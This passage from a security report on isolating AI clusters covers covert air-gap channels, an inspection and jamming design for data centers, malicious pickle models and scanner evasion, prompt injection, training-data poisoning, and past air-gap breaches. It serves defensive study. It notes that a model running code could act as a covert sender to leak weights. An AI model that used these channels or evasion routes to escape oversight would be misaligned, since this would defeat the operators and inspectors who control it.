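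MIRI suggests that inspectors switch on a radio source inside the enclosure and measure what leaks out. A company could adapt this method for use between full tests. A permanently installed source could reveal a worn gasket the same day. The SL5 draft bans wireless devices from Red Zones, so it would need an exception for the source.

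## Covert channels out of an isolated machine

Shielding and filters also have to stop signals that a program inside the computer sends on purpose.

### A sender inside and a receiver in range

A covert channel across an air gap needs a sender on the isolated side and a receiver within range. The sender is usually malware, which an attacker must get onto the isolated computer through an infected drive, a supplier or an insider. Researchers mostly assume this step has succeeded and measure what happens afterwards.

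An AI model that runs its own code is already inside the isolated machine, so it could act as the sender in a covert channel. Many of these channels don't require administrator rights, so taking those rights away from the model wouldn't prevent it from using those channels.

The receiver is often harder to set up than the sender. *COVID-bit* (Guri, 2022) used a phone or laptop with a $1 antenna, which an insider or visitor would have to carry to within a couple of meters of the computer. *PowerHammer* (2018) assumes that someone clamps a probe around a power line and connects it to a small computer that passes on the data. Keeping phones out of a Red Zone and guarding the space around it therefore helps even if malware gets in. A model without a human accomplice would have to take over a nearby device with a suitable sensor and an outside connection. Most of these channels also run one way,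 so the sender gets no confirmation that anything is receiving the signal.

### Rates and distances

The fastest channel that needs only software is BitJabber, which uses radio waves from the clock of a computer's main memory. *BitJabber* (2020), by Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, reports a speed of 300 kilobits per second (kbit/s). Their later paper, *A High-Speed, Long-Distance and Wall-Penetrating Covert Channel Based on EM Emanations* (2022), compares it with 20 other channels. The table combines their figures with those MIRI collected for purpose-built ultrasound hardware.

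| Medium | Sender | Rate | Distance or barrier | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from the memory clock | Software | 300 kbit/s | Antenna close to the computer | Metal shielding |
| Radio from the memory clock | Software | 100 kbit/s | 15 cm concrete wall | Metal shielding |
| Radio designed for long range | Software | 14 bit/s | 250 m | Metal shielding |
| Hard-drive indicator light | Software | 4 kbit/s | 20 m, in plain view | Opaque walls |
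| Power line | Software | 1 kbit/s | Probe on the computer's power line | Power filter |
| Ultrasound from ordinary speakers | Software | 230 bit/s | 11 m | Removing speakers |
| Magnetic field through a metal cage | Software | 40 bit/s | Up to 1.5 m | Distance |
| Heat | Software | 8 bits per hour | 0.4 m | Distance |
| Ultrasound in air | Purpose-built hardware | 800 kbit/s | 0.7 m | Inspection, metal sheets |
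| Ultrasound in air | Purpose-built hardware | 180 kbit/s | 6 m | Inspection, metal sheets |
| Ultrasound in steel | Purpose-built hardware | 17 Mbit/s | 6.35 cm of steel | Air between racks |

Zhan and colleagues list each channel's highest rate and longest distance separately, so a channel may not achieve both at once. They also had to estimate some values from the original papers. A terabyte of weights would take about ten months to leak at 300 kbit/s and more than 60 years at 4 kbit/s.

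### Radio from the memory clock

Zhan and colleagues tested BitJabber on two Dell desktop computers in an ordinary office. At 300 kbit/s, with the antenna close to the computer, fewer than 1 percent of the bits were wrong. With a computer half a meter from a 15-centimeter concrete wall and the antenna in the next office, the error rate stayed below 0.5 percent at 100 kbit/s. They could pick up a usable signal about 3 meters from a computer in a metal case, and more than 8 meters away when they replaced the case's metal plate with tempered glass. In 2022 they extended the tests to newer memory and reported a range of more than 6 meters.

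Zhan and colleagues also tried to reproduce an older channel, GSMem, and their measurements suggest that results depend heavily on the laboratory. GSMem's inventors reported an error rate of 0.087 percent at 1 kbit/s. Zhan and colleagues measured 4.7 percent with a cheaper receiver close to the computer, and 38 percent through the concrete wall. Yu, Fu and colleagues argue more generally that ideal radio conditions and fixed positions make demonstrations with memory emissions "less convincing". BitJabber would be harder to receive in a hall full of servers than in an office, because thousands of memory clocks would be running at similar frequencies.

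Metal shielding works well against this channel because the signal is at several hundred megahertz. Zhan and colleagues also suggest running a program that accesses memory irregularly, which disturbs the sender's timing, or varying the memory clock in a secret random pattern. They found plain random noise less useful because the receiver's processing spreads the noise out while concentrating the signal. Noise that imitates the clock's pattern should work better. A defender could also monitor the frequencies around the clock, where BitJabber's transmissions are easy to see.

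### Magnetic fields through a shield

Metal is much less effective against slowly changing magnetic fields. *ODINI* (2018) calculates that a closed metal box with walls 0.5 to 3 millimeters thick weakens fields below 50 hertz by at most 5 decibels (dB). According to *Mind The Gap* (2024), a survey of air-gap attacks, a nearby smartphone can pick up some of these fields.

MIRI gives ODINI's result as 40 bit/s at 1.5 meters through a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. This probably overstates the threat. Zhan and colleagues list an error rate of 30 percent at 40 bit/s. At that error rate, even perfect error correction could deliver only about 12 percent of the raw rate, or 5 bit/s. In ODINI's test at 20 centimeters, the signal was 29 dB above the noise. If the magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance, as the ODINI paper assumes, the signal would be about 52 dB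 weaker at 1.5 meters, well below the noise. The sender would probably have to transmit much more slowly at that distance.

A newer experiment with GPUs is more worrying at short range. In *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (2026), Xiao, Feng and Han used a $3 magnetic sensor to receive more than 130 bit/s from three consumer GPUs at 10 centimeters, with error rates of 1.2 to 3 percent. They then put the computer in a Faraday cage, hid the sensor in a nearby drawer, and received 72 bit/s with 0.9 percent of the bits wrong. With error correction, they recovered a 256-byte private key intact at 41 bit/s. Sending the key at that rate would take about 50 seconds.

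The magnetic signal faded quickly with distance, and the longest range Xiao and colleagues tested was 35 centimeters. A few meters of guarded floor around a shielded rack should therefore be a good defense against it. The GPU also sent the same data by radio, which they received 14 meters away when there was no shielding. A company needs both metal to stop the radio waves and distance to weaken the magnetic field.

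### Power lines

PowerHammer sends data by varying a computer's power use at 5 to 24 kilohertz, because lower frequencies were too noisy. Above 12 kilohertz, a server's signal was 15 dB weaker than a desktop computer's, which is encouraging for data centers.

The 1 kbit/s rate applies to a probe on the line that feeds the computer. *BeatCoin* (2018), a paper on stealing cryptocurrency keys, reports a rate of 10 bit/s at the building's electrical panel, which is still fast enough to leak a 256-bit key in 26 seconds. Wolf and colleagues tested a more realistic target, a virtual machine on a rack of several servers, and could read at least 1 bit/s from a nearby outlet.

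A filter that meets NSA 94-106 covers all the frequencies PowerHammer used, but one tested only from 14 kilohertz upward might let part of the signal through.

### Hidden hardware

Software has to use parts designed for other work. Someone who can hide a purpose-built transmitter in a server can send data much faster. Power-line modems sold for home use carry several megabits per second, and the fastest ultrasound experiments were faster still.

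The ultrasound results in metal come from favorable conditions. The researchers pressed transducers onto clean, flat surfaces with a gel that helps sound pass into the metal. Through two steel plates with 10 centimeters of fluid between them, the rate was only 19.2 kbit/s. Cooling water might also carry electrical signals between racks at hundreds of kbit/s, but this is MIRI's own rough calculation.

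A foreign spy would have to plant this hardware without the company discovering it. In an international inspection, the company itself might be cheating and could install both the transmitter and the receiver in its own building. The inspector therefore has to consider every medium that could carry data outside the monitored cables.

### The Shannon-Hartley limit

Nobody can test every device that a cheating operator might build, but physics limits how fast any of them can send. The Shannon-Hartley formula gives the maximum rate as

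C = B × log₂(1 + S/N),

where C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, S is the signal's power and N is the noise power in that band. The formula assumes that the noise is random and equally strong across the band. A real device will always be somewhat slower.

Slow magnetic channels have little bandwidth. With 50 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, the limit is about 500 bit/s. Radio channels can use a billion hertz or more, so the defender has to reduce the signal or add noise. To hold 1 gigahertz of bandwidth to 1 kbit/s,

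log₂(1 + S/N) = 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.000001,

S/N = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.0000007.

The signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or 62 dB below it. When the signal is this weak, capacity is almost proportional to signal power, so each further 10 dB reduction in the signal cuts the rate tenfold. Holding the channel to 1 bit/s would require a signal about 92 dB below the noise.

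The sender gains almost nothing by concentrating the same power in a narrower band. A 1 MHz band contains a thousandth of the noise, so the signal is only 32 dB below it, but the band is also a thousandth as wide, so the limit is still about 1 kbit/s. This limit holds only if the defender's noise covers the whole range evenly, because the sender can use any quiet gap a jammer leaves.

### MIRI's design for inspected data centers

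In May 2026, MIRI proposed a way to apply this limit to AI data centers under an international agreement. Inspectors would install network taps, devices that record traffic on the declared fiber links, to check which models the operator runs and whether it is training new ones. The taps are useful only if little data can bypass them, so MIRI wants to hold all other channels to a few kbit/s.

The design starts with site security. Guards, cameras and motion sensors protect the defenses from tampering, and inspectors from several organizations watch one another.

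The inspectors put a thin metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, with more sheet metal between the racks. They also put jammers inside the enclosure, one aimed at each rack. The jammers transmit random noise that the operator can't predict and subtract, and the enclosure keeps most of this noise from disturbing the rest of the building. If the metal weakens a signal by 40 dB and the noise at the receiver is 22 dB stronger than the original signal, the total is the 62 dB that the formula requires.

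This sum is valid only if the jamming reaches the receiver at full strength. It should do so for a receiver in a neighboring rack that has its own jammer. Outside the enclosure, the metal has weakened the jamming noise as much as the signal, so either the jammer must overpower the signal by itself or the enclosure must reduce both below the natural background noise.

Next to the jammer, the inspectors place a sensor that detects forbidden transmissions. The main difficulty is detecting them through the jamming. The jammer can pause at moments the operator can't predict, too briefly for a hidden transmitter to react. Or the sensor can subtract the noise, because the inspectors know exactly what the jammer is sending. MIRI cites a demonstration with ordinary radios that removed 39 dB of the noise. An operator who wants to avoid detection has to transmit very weakly, which further lowers the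 maximum data rate.

Signals can also travel through solids and liquids, so the inspectors break those paths. They leave air between the racks and the enclosure and put vibration isolation underneath. Cooling water falls through the air into a transparent tank, which interrupts sound in the water and would expose a cable hidden in the pipe. A glass plate under each rack shatters if someone drills up through the floor.

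Power cables are the hardest path to secure because the servers need them. Even good filters usually let through about 10 kilohertz of bandwidth. If the signal there is as strong as the noise, each cable can carry about 10 kbit/s, and the 64 cables of an eight-rack group can carry 640 kbit/s. MIRI would add jamming with noise subtraction on each cable and expects this to reduce the limit to tens of bits per second per cable. But even 30 bit/s per cable totals about 2 kbit/s, a large part of what the whole design can tolerate.

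Finally, inspectors arrive unannounced to look for hidden transmitters and cables. They can measure leakage from the enclosures, open servers, X-ray parts, or take a few machines apart completely. If a share p of the machines contains hidden hardware and each inspection would find it, the chance of catching at least one among n machines is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of machines contain hidden hardware, inspecting 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding some. MIRI also considers destroying ten racks per inspection, which would give only about a 10 percent chance of detection if 1 percent of racks were altered. Destructive inspection therefore works mainly as a threat, unless cheating requires changes to many racks. These figures assume that inspectors always find hidden hardware in the machines they examine, which is generous because a state could hide it inside a chip.

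### Why inspectors can tolerate a small leak

A few kbit/s is useless for ordinary training across several groups of racks and very slow for copying weights. At 5 kbit/s, copying even a fairly small model, with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, would take more than three years. MIRI can therefore accept 62 dB of shielding, whereas a defender who wanted to stop almost everything might need 92 dB or more. It estimates that the parts would cost less than 1 percent as much as the cluster.

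Inspectors also have an advantage because an operator that cheats has to stay hidden. An operator caught once may lose the whole agreement, so it has to get past every sensor and inspection each time it cheats, whereas a foreign spy who gets caught can deny everything and try again elsewhere. However, Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* points out that an operator could practice on a replica of the defenses or dismiss an alarm as a malfunction. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate alarms.

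The same leak would be far too large for a company protecting encryption keys or research code. Even within the inspection system, Cankaya writes that there is "practically no tolerance" for leaks to inspectors when they analyze an operator's confidential records in a sealed room. A company that wants to contain a model is in a similar position, because even short messages matter.

For inspectors, the acceptable rate depends on the rule they want to enforce. At roughly four characters per token, 5 kbit/s can carry about 150 tokens of plain text per second, enough for three conversations with a fast chatbot at once, and compression would allow more. A hidden user could also send one short question, let many copies of a model work on it for hours, and receive a short answer. MIRI calls such rates borderline useless for splitting a hidden model across separate groups of racks, but that assessment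 doesn't apply to a model that fits inside one group. The design therefore looks much better suited to preventing hidden training than forbidden uses of an approved model, which Cankaya considers the hardest violation to detect.

### An untested design

MIRI's design came out of a three-week literature survey, and nobody has built a prototype. MIRI expects governments to want a prototype, and a team that tries to defeat it, before they rely on the design. Cankaya lists a hardware demonstration of jamming with a working sensor among the open problems, and asks what an operator could do with a given amount of hidden bandwidth.

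The individual parts are credible because shielding, jamming and filtering are established techniques. It is less certain that they can be combined around racks that need a lot of air, water and power. MIRI believes its list of possible channels is complete and invites readers to find gaps. If a reader found a fast channel missing from the list, the limits on all the others would matter much less.

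If time were short, MIRI would first address radio signals from standard components and signals on power lines, since an operator could use both without hiding any hardware. The same order makes sense for protecting secrets, but a company would need stronger shielding and filters than MIRI proposes.

### Evidence from real attacks

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a spy using only software to send secrets out of an unmodified computer by radio, sound, heat, light or power. The closest known example is COTTONMOUTH, a USB connector with a hidden radio, listed in a leaked catalogue of NSA equipment. *USBee* (Guri, Monitz and Elovici, 2016) cites it as a precedent for its own channel, which uses an ordinary USB device instead. *PowerHammer* states that attackers used COTTONMOUTH to communicate with air-gapped networks, but a catalogue entry doesn't identify a target or show what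 anyone stole.

COTTONMOUTH is evidence that a state was willing to plant a radio, and a planted radio is much faster and more reliable than most of the software channels. Attackers have also got malware into air-gapped networks. *PowerHammer* names three groups or programs capable of this: Turla, Red October and Fanny. A spy who can plant both a radio and malware may have little use for a channel that sends a few bits per second to a phone two meters away.

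The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because a successful covert channel leaves no network logs and a victim that discovered one would probably keep it secret. Metal shielding, power filters and a ban on phones are worth the effort because they counter most of the published software channels and also protect against accidental emissions. Jammers and falling water make sense mainly when the building's operator may be the one cheating.

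## Vetting data before it enters

Malware can't use a covert channel until it is inside the isolated machine, and one way in is a file that somebody imports on purpose. An air-gapped AI cluster still needs large deliveries of data from outside, so a careful company holds each delivery in a staging area, a separate system where staff and software examine it before admitting it to the isolated network.

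### What an isolated cluster imports

Training data makes up most of the incoming data by volume. Developers collect web archives, scientific papers, code, images and video. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI data centers often store this data in its original format. At about four characters per token, 15 trillion tokens of text take up 60 terabytes, not counting images.

The cluster also needs software. Training programs rely on drivers for the AI chips and on libraries such as PyTorch, which rely on many smaller packages. Researchers may want to download openly available models to test or adapt. The software needs updates because an intruder or a misaligned model inside the cluster can exploit a known flaw without an internet connection.

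A company can import less by reusing what it has. OpenAI's models already practice on stored web pages, and researchers can use a local copy of a package collection for months. But a company that automates AI research will probably want new papers and code every day, and each delivery gives an attacker another chance.

Malware that corrupts experiments or deletes results does its damage inside the cluster, so the attacker doesn't need a way to get data out. An imported web page could also carry a message from an outside accomplice to a model, although the model would need another channel to reply.

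### Executable content

Executable content is any part of a file that makes a computer carry out the author's instructions when someone opens, loads, unpacks or installs the file. It is easy to overlook in a file that seems to contain only data. The table lists the main ways a file can run code or do similar harm.

| File | What the user expects | What can happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Model in Python's pickle format | Loading reads the stored weights | Loading runs code that the author put in the file |
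| Office document | Opening displays text or a table | Small programs in the document, called macros, run |
| Software package | Installation copies files into place | An installation script runs with the installer's privileges |
| Compressed archive | Unpacking fills one folder | The archive writes outside that folder, perhaps over a program that runs later |
| Malformed image, font or PDF | A viewer displays it | The file exploits a flaw in the viewer and takes control of it |

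Pickle files, macros and installation scripts run code by design, so a company can look for them and ban or remove them. A malformed file that exploits a flaw in the software reading it is harder to rule out, because it may contain nothing that looks like a program. A malware scanner also has to read the file, so an attacker can target the staging area's own tools.

### Pickle and safetensors

Pickle is Python's built-in method for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions that a small interpreter within Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Most of the instructions create lists or fill in values, but some look up a function by name and call it. These calls let pickle save almost any Python object. They also let an attacker run code on the computer of anyone who loads a file the attacker wrote.

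*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls pickle a code-based format. Data-based formats can hold only the kinds of data that a fixed scheme allows. Hugging Face created one of these, safetensors, so that people could share weights without the risk of running someone else's code (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). A safetensors file has a short header listing the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, so it gives the loading program no instructions to follow.

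Many models still use pickle. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80 percent of openly shared models used it in 2023. It reports that monthly downloads from pickle repositories on Hugging Face rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. According to *PickleBall* (2025), 21 percent of models were available only as pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

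Pickle seems to be less common among newer models. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3 percent of them. This isn't directly comparable with the 21 percent, since the two studies counted different things. Some of the repositories with pickle files came from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so an importer can't avoid the format just by sticking to well-known publishers.

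Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in place, so a company should copy only the files it needs from a repository. Some repositories also contain Python code for running the model. That code needs its own checks even if the weights are in a safe format.

### One archive in the staging area

Suppose a university research group publishes an archive containing a PDF of a paper, a Word document with notes, a model in pickle format, a small Python package and 100,000 saved web pages. A company wants to bring all of it into an air-gapped cluster.

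Staff first compare the archive's hash, or digital fingerprint, with the one the university published. A hash on the same website as the archive gives little protection against tampering, because someone who breaks into the site can replace both. If the university also signed the archive, staff check the signature with its public key. These checks reveal damage during the download and tampering by anyone who lacks the university's signing key. They don't reveal malicious content that the university's own researchers included, knowingly or not.

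Next, staff unpack the archive on a machine that has no network connection and that they erase after each job. If the archive writes outside its folder, it can damage only that machine. The machine could be virtual, but OpenAI's red-teaming agents escaped from virtual machines, and a malicious file could exploit similar bugs. A separate physical computer is safer, although some malware can hide in firmware, where erasing the disk doesn't remove it.

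Software then identifies each file by its content, because a file's name can be misleading. Qin and colleagues examined 1,266 files that had names suggesting pickle but no valid scan result from Hugging Face, and found that only 685 used pickle. Comparing a file with its description also helps. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) report finding a malicious file of about 10 kilobytes in a repository that supposedly held a model of roughly 300 megabytes. However, an attacker can build a file that is valid in two formats, so that the checker reads it as one and the program that later opens it reads it as the other. The company can reject such files, but only if its software recognizes both formats.

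The company now rejects each file or converts it to a plainer format. It can extract the text from the web pages and discard the scripts. It can turn each page of the Word document and the PDF into an image and build a new document from the images. This removes macros and most malformed content, but the new document has no working formulas or links. The conversion software has to open the original, so it also belongs on a disposable machine.

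Converting the pickle model to safetensors raises the same problem, since somebody has to load the pickle file to get the weights out. A restricted loader reduces the danger by calling only functions on an approved list. *PickleBall* describes a tool that builds such a list for each machine learning library. In Ali and Case's tests, it blocked all 84 malicious files but also 51 of 252 harmless ones. If it rejects the university's model, the company can ask for a safetensors version instead of loosening the rules. Conversion removes executable code but preserves the weights, including any hidden behavior trained into them.

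The Python package can't become plain data, because the company wants to run it. Staff can import the source code, remove or rewrite the installation script, and build the package themselves. This keeps out malicious code that an attacker has hidden only in the prebuilt version. Reviewers still have to understand the source code of the package and all its dependencies. Nobody is likely to read all the code in a large library, so the package should run with as few privileges as possible once inside.

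Scanners compare both the original and the converted files with known malware and look for suspicious function calls. A hit in an original is useful even if conversion would have removed the danger, because it suggests the source is compromised or hostile. A scanner is much less likely to catch malware that someone wrote for this one target and tested against the same scanner.

A person reviews anything that the software flags or can't process, and can notice when a file doesn't belong, such as a program for reading passwords in an archive about protein structures. But people can't read everything. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would read 30 million words, so it would take more than 370,000 people a year to read 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words.

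Approved files then cross into the isolated network through a data diode or on a disk. The receiving side recalculates their hashes, which confirms that they are the files that passed the checks, but not that the checks were right. A disk is as strictly one-way as a diode only if it never leaves the isolated side. With either method, a person has to start each transfer to preserve the air gap.

Finally, the staging area logs where each file came from, its hash, which tools checked it and who approved it. The log helps the company trace an attack, though it doesn't stop one. Guo and Tomlinson want operators to be able to follow data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights. If the university later announces that someone tampered with its archive, the company can look up which models trained on it. If the operator can't edit the log, an inspector could also use it to check whether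 the operator had imported weights from an undeclared site.

### How well scanners find malicious models

Public model sites can't require every user to convert files, so they rely heavily on scanners. According to its *Hub documentation*, Hugging Face scans public repositories with its own tools and those of a partner, Protect AI. The results of these scans show how far an importer can trust them.

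Ali and Case tested seven tools on 252 harmless and 84 malicious files. The table shows five of the tools. Their own tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model while recording the system calls the model makes.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PickleBall* | Allows only approved functions | 84 | 51 |
| ModelAudit | Examines the file without running it | 82 | 91 |
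| PickleScan | Examines the file without running it | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Examines the file without running it | 75 | 16 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and watches | 47 | 0 |

The other two tools, Fickling and DynaHug, flagged every harmless file. ModelShield's score is low partly because of how "malicious" was defined. Of the 37 malicious files it missed, 23 ran but did only harmless things, such as printing a message. Another nine needed Windows or other software that the test machine lacked. A staging area can miss malicious files for the same reason if its test machine differs from the computers in the cluster. An attacker can also write code that waits for a certain date or input, which a test of a few seconds is unlikely to trigger.

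Ali and Case then used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites between March 25 and May 5, 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face, and classed two of those as real-world malware. One of these had 108 downloads by the time ModelShield flagged it, three days after its upload. By August 19, they had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, two of which they also classed as real-world malware.

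The tools that don't run the files caught between 29 percent (ModelScan) and 93 percent (ModelAudit) of the first 41. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 56 percent. ModelShield caught all of them, but only because Ali and Case had used it to find them. They also ran all the scanners on 10,000 models, which gives a fairer comparison. The scanners that don't run files raised alerts on 565 models, of which only eight were malicious, and ModelShield caught five of the eight. With so few malicious models, the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a company should use both methods.

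The 557 false alarms are a serious problem for the reviewers. At ten minutes per alert, someone would spend about 94 hours finding eight malicious models, and might well get careless. Qin and colleagues similarly found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of their 706 harmless models, including all 21 that Hugging Face had labeled "unsafe". Hugging Face had labeled another 2,998 files "caution", about a third of all files with a valid result, so a company that imported only files labeled "safe" would have to do without many popular models.

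Counts of alerts can therefore make the threat look much larger than it is. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models as of April 2025, after scans of 4.47 million model versions. Protect AI sells scanning tools, and its figure counts issues, not confirmed malware. In their scans of Hugging Face, Ali and Case confirmed about one malicious model in 2,300, and many of the malicious models were probably tests or demonstrations.

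### Why scanners miss things

A scanner may read a file differently from the program that later loads it. Heise online's *Hugging Face* describes a 2025 case in which two models on the Hugging Face site contained malicious code that the site's scanners hadn't flagged. PickleScan apparently didn't recognize one of the files as pickle. The model the researchers examined looked like a proof of concept, so it isn't evidence of a successful attack. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on malicious files packed in unusual ways. None of the scanners could process any of the files, although common machine learning software would have loaded them.

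Many scanners also work from a list of dangerous functions, but Python and its libraries contain so many functions that an attacker can often find an unlisted one that does the same thing. Adding more to the list causes more false alarms, because harmless models use some of those functions too. Ali and Case collected 29 published ways around scanners. They tested four scanners that check files without running them, and each missed at least one. Qin and colleagues found another way, which disguises the function a file calls, and ModelScan missed every example of it.

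Scanners are improving. Qin and colleagues' tool, DITTO, follows a pickle file's instructions step by step without carrying out the dangerous ones, then checks whether each function call makes sense for rebuilding a model. It caught all 92 malicious files in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the 959 harmless ones. They built both the tool and the collection, so it could do worse on attacks they didn't anticipate. Anyone can download most of these scanners, which lets an attacker keep adjusting a file until it passes.

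Unlike a public site, an AI company can turn files away. A ban on bringing pickle files into the isolated network doesn't depend on recognizing malicious ones. The company then needs scanners mainly to protect the conversion step and to check software, which has no plain format available.

### Text that gives a model instructions

Text can carry an attack even after all executable code is removed, because a language model may act on what it reads. If a web page contains an instruction for AI systems to ignore their task and do something else, a model that reads the page may follow that instruction. This is called prompt injection. The instruction can survive conversion to plain text, and a malware scanner has nothing to detect because the instruction contains no code.

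Conversion can make the problem worse. If an attacker puts white text on a white page, a human reviewer won't notice it, but software that extracts the text will pass it to the model like any other sentence. Turning the page into an image and running text recognition on it would remove invisible text, but not an instruction in ordinary print.

In an air-gapped cluster, an injected instruction can't make a model upload files to a website, but it could make a research agent falsify a result or weaken a security setting. Thiergart and colleagues also warn about code that contains messages for the AI systems that review it. A company that uses a model to screen imports would be exposed to this attack in the staging area, because the model has to read the suspicious text to judge it.

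Guo and Tomlinson argue that solving this problem requires protection in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. For example, a company could let one model read outside text and pass on only a fixed set of answers, such as a category and a date, to the models that do sensitive work. A hijacked reading model could still give wrong answers, but it couldn't pass on new instructions. This works for sorting papers, but not for a research agent that needs to understand them in detail.

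### Poisoned training data

Text can also change a model permanently if it becomes part of the training data. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents that teach the model a hidden behavior, often one that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. The model behaves normally in tests that don't include the phrase.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, published an experiment that contradicts a once reasonable assumption that an attacker would have to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever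 the phrase appeared.

With 250 documents, the attack worked on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the training data. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work reliably.

Producing gibberish is a simple behavior that does little harm. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to sabotage code or leak secrets, or that the number would stay the same for frontier models, which are far larger. Later training might also weaken the hidden behavior. Still, the result is worrying for people who screen data, because almost anyone can publish 250 web pages.

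A filter that misses a few documents may be good enough against ordinary spam, but not against this attack. Suppose a company screens a billion documents with a detector that catches 90 percent of poisoned ones. The attacker can compensate by publishing 2,500 documents instead of 250. If the detector also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless documents, reviewers will have to pick out the 2,250 poisoned documents from about a million flagged ones. At a minute each, the review would take about eight person-years. A large company could afford that, but the reviewers might not recognize a well-written poisoned document, and the 250 the detector missed would already be in the training data.

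Random checks wouldn't help much either. If 250 poisoned documents remained among a billion, a random sample of 100,000 would have only about a 2.5 percent chance of including even one.

### The draft SL5 rules

Thiergart and colleagues require a company to receive all outside data in staging areas that are physically separate from its internal systems. Data may enter only after it passes screening, and the company has to quarantine whatever fails. The screening covers anything a model might take as input, including prompts, code, configuration files, images, audio and video. Training data and infrastructure code must meet stricter thresholds than lower-risk material.

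The draft treats poisoned data and prompt injections as malicious code, so the usual procedures for alerts, updates and false alarms apply to them. The company also has to keep samples of the attacks it detects and record which version of each detector checked which data, so that staff can scan older data again when a detector improves. Rescanning is sensible, but it doesn't fix a model that has already trained on poisoned data. The company may have to retrain that model or stop trusting it with sensitive work.

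The draft is inconsistent about human review. Its overview states that data stays isolated until it has gone through both automated detection and human review. The detailed rules require human review only for quarantined data, and let the company review just a sample of that. Only the narrower rule is practical for a web archive, but under it, poisoned documents that the software fails to flag enter without human review.

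Thiergart and colleagues admit that robust detection of such content "remains an open research problem" and that the best available defenses are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They ask companies to invest in research but don't say how anyone would test or certify a detector. A company could therefore follow every import rule in the draft and still train a model on data poisoned by a state attacker.

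Until detection improves, a company can reduce its exposure by choosing its sources more carefully. It could train its most sensitive models only on web archives from before a certain date, which would exclude anything an attacker published later. It could also limit how many documents it accepts from any one source, although an attacker could spread malicious documents across many websites. Neither measure makes a model trained on the open web trustworthy, so the company should still restrict what such a model can do inside the cluster without a second check.

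## Breaches by removable media, insiders and supply chains

A staging area checks only what people bring through it. In the best-known breaches of isolated networks, malware crossed the air gap on USB drives that somebody plugged in, often during ordinary work. An attacker can also recruit a person who already has access, or alter equipment before delivery.

### US military networks, 2008

In 2008, a worm called agent.btz spread through networks of US Central Command, which was running the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The worm copied itself from computer to computer on removable drives. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, said in a 2010 public talk, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs LIVE*, that someone in the Middle East had used a thumb drive to move data from unclassified networks to classified ones. Until then, the Pentagon hadn't thought that anyone could penetrate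 its classified networks.

The worm had already circulated on the internet for months, according to the Washington Post article *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*. In October 2008, NSA analysts found it on SIPRNet, which the Defense and State departments use for classified material. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, reports that the military took nearly 14 months to remove it and banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010. Dawn reported that new versions were still causing trouble on US networks three years after the breach.

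It is unclear whether the attackers obtained anything. SIPRNet had only very limited connections to the public internet, which would have made it hard for the worm to receive commands or send files out. (Having any automated connection meant that it wasn't air-gapped by NIST's definition.) Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service, but some people who had worked on the clean-up told Shachtman that the evidence was never clear. The security company Symantec had rated the worm's parent version a very low risk. Lynn conceded that agent.btz wasn't the most capable threat, but said the damage it did was a reason to change strategy.

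Whoever was behind it, a crude worm crossed the air gap because staff carried data by hand and Windows could automatically start a program on a drive. The clean-up took so long partly because the military didn't know what was on its own network. The general in charge of US Strategic Command said he asked how many computers there were and couldn't get an answer in over a month. An AI company without a complete list of its machines would have the same difficulty proving an infection was gone.

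### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, was built for sabotage. According to CyberScoop's *How one security researcher used radio signals to hop an air gap*, suspected US and Israeli operatives got the malware across an air gap, and it then damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet exploited a flaw in the way Windows handled shortcut files, so it could run from a USB drive without the user deliberately starting a program. SecurityWeek reports that it also collected information about Siemens engineering projects on the computers it infected. The physical damage happened inside the plant, so a limit on outgoing data wouldn't have prevented it.

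### GoldenJackal

In 2024, the Slovak security company ESET described attacks by GoldenJackal, an espionage group that had built two sets of tools for reaching air-gapped computers. The earliest known victim was a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus, where ESET detected the group's tools in 2019 and 2021. From May 2022 to March 2024, the group repeatedly attacked a national government organization in an EU country. ESET found the newer tools in May 2022 and only later connected them to GoldenJackal and to the embassy attacks. ESET doesn't know how the group first got into either victim's systems.

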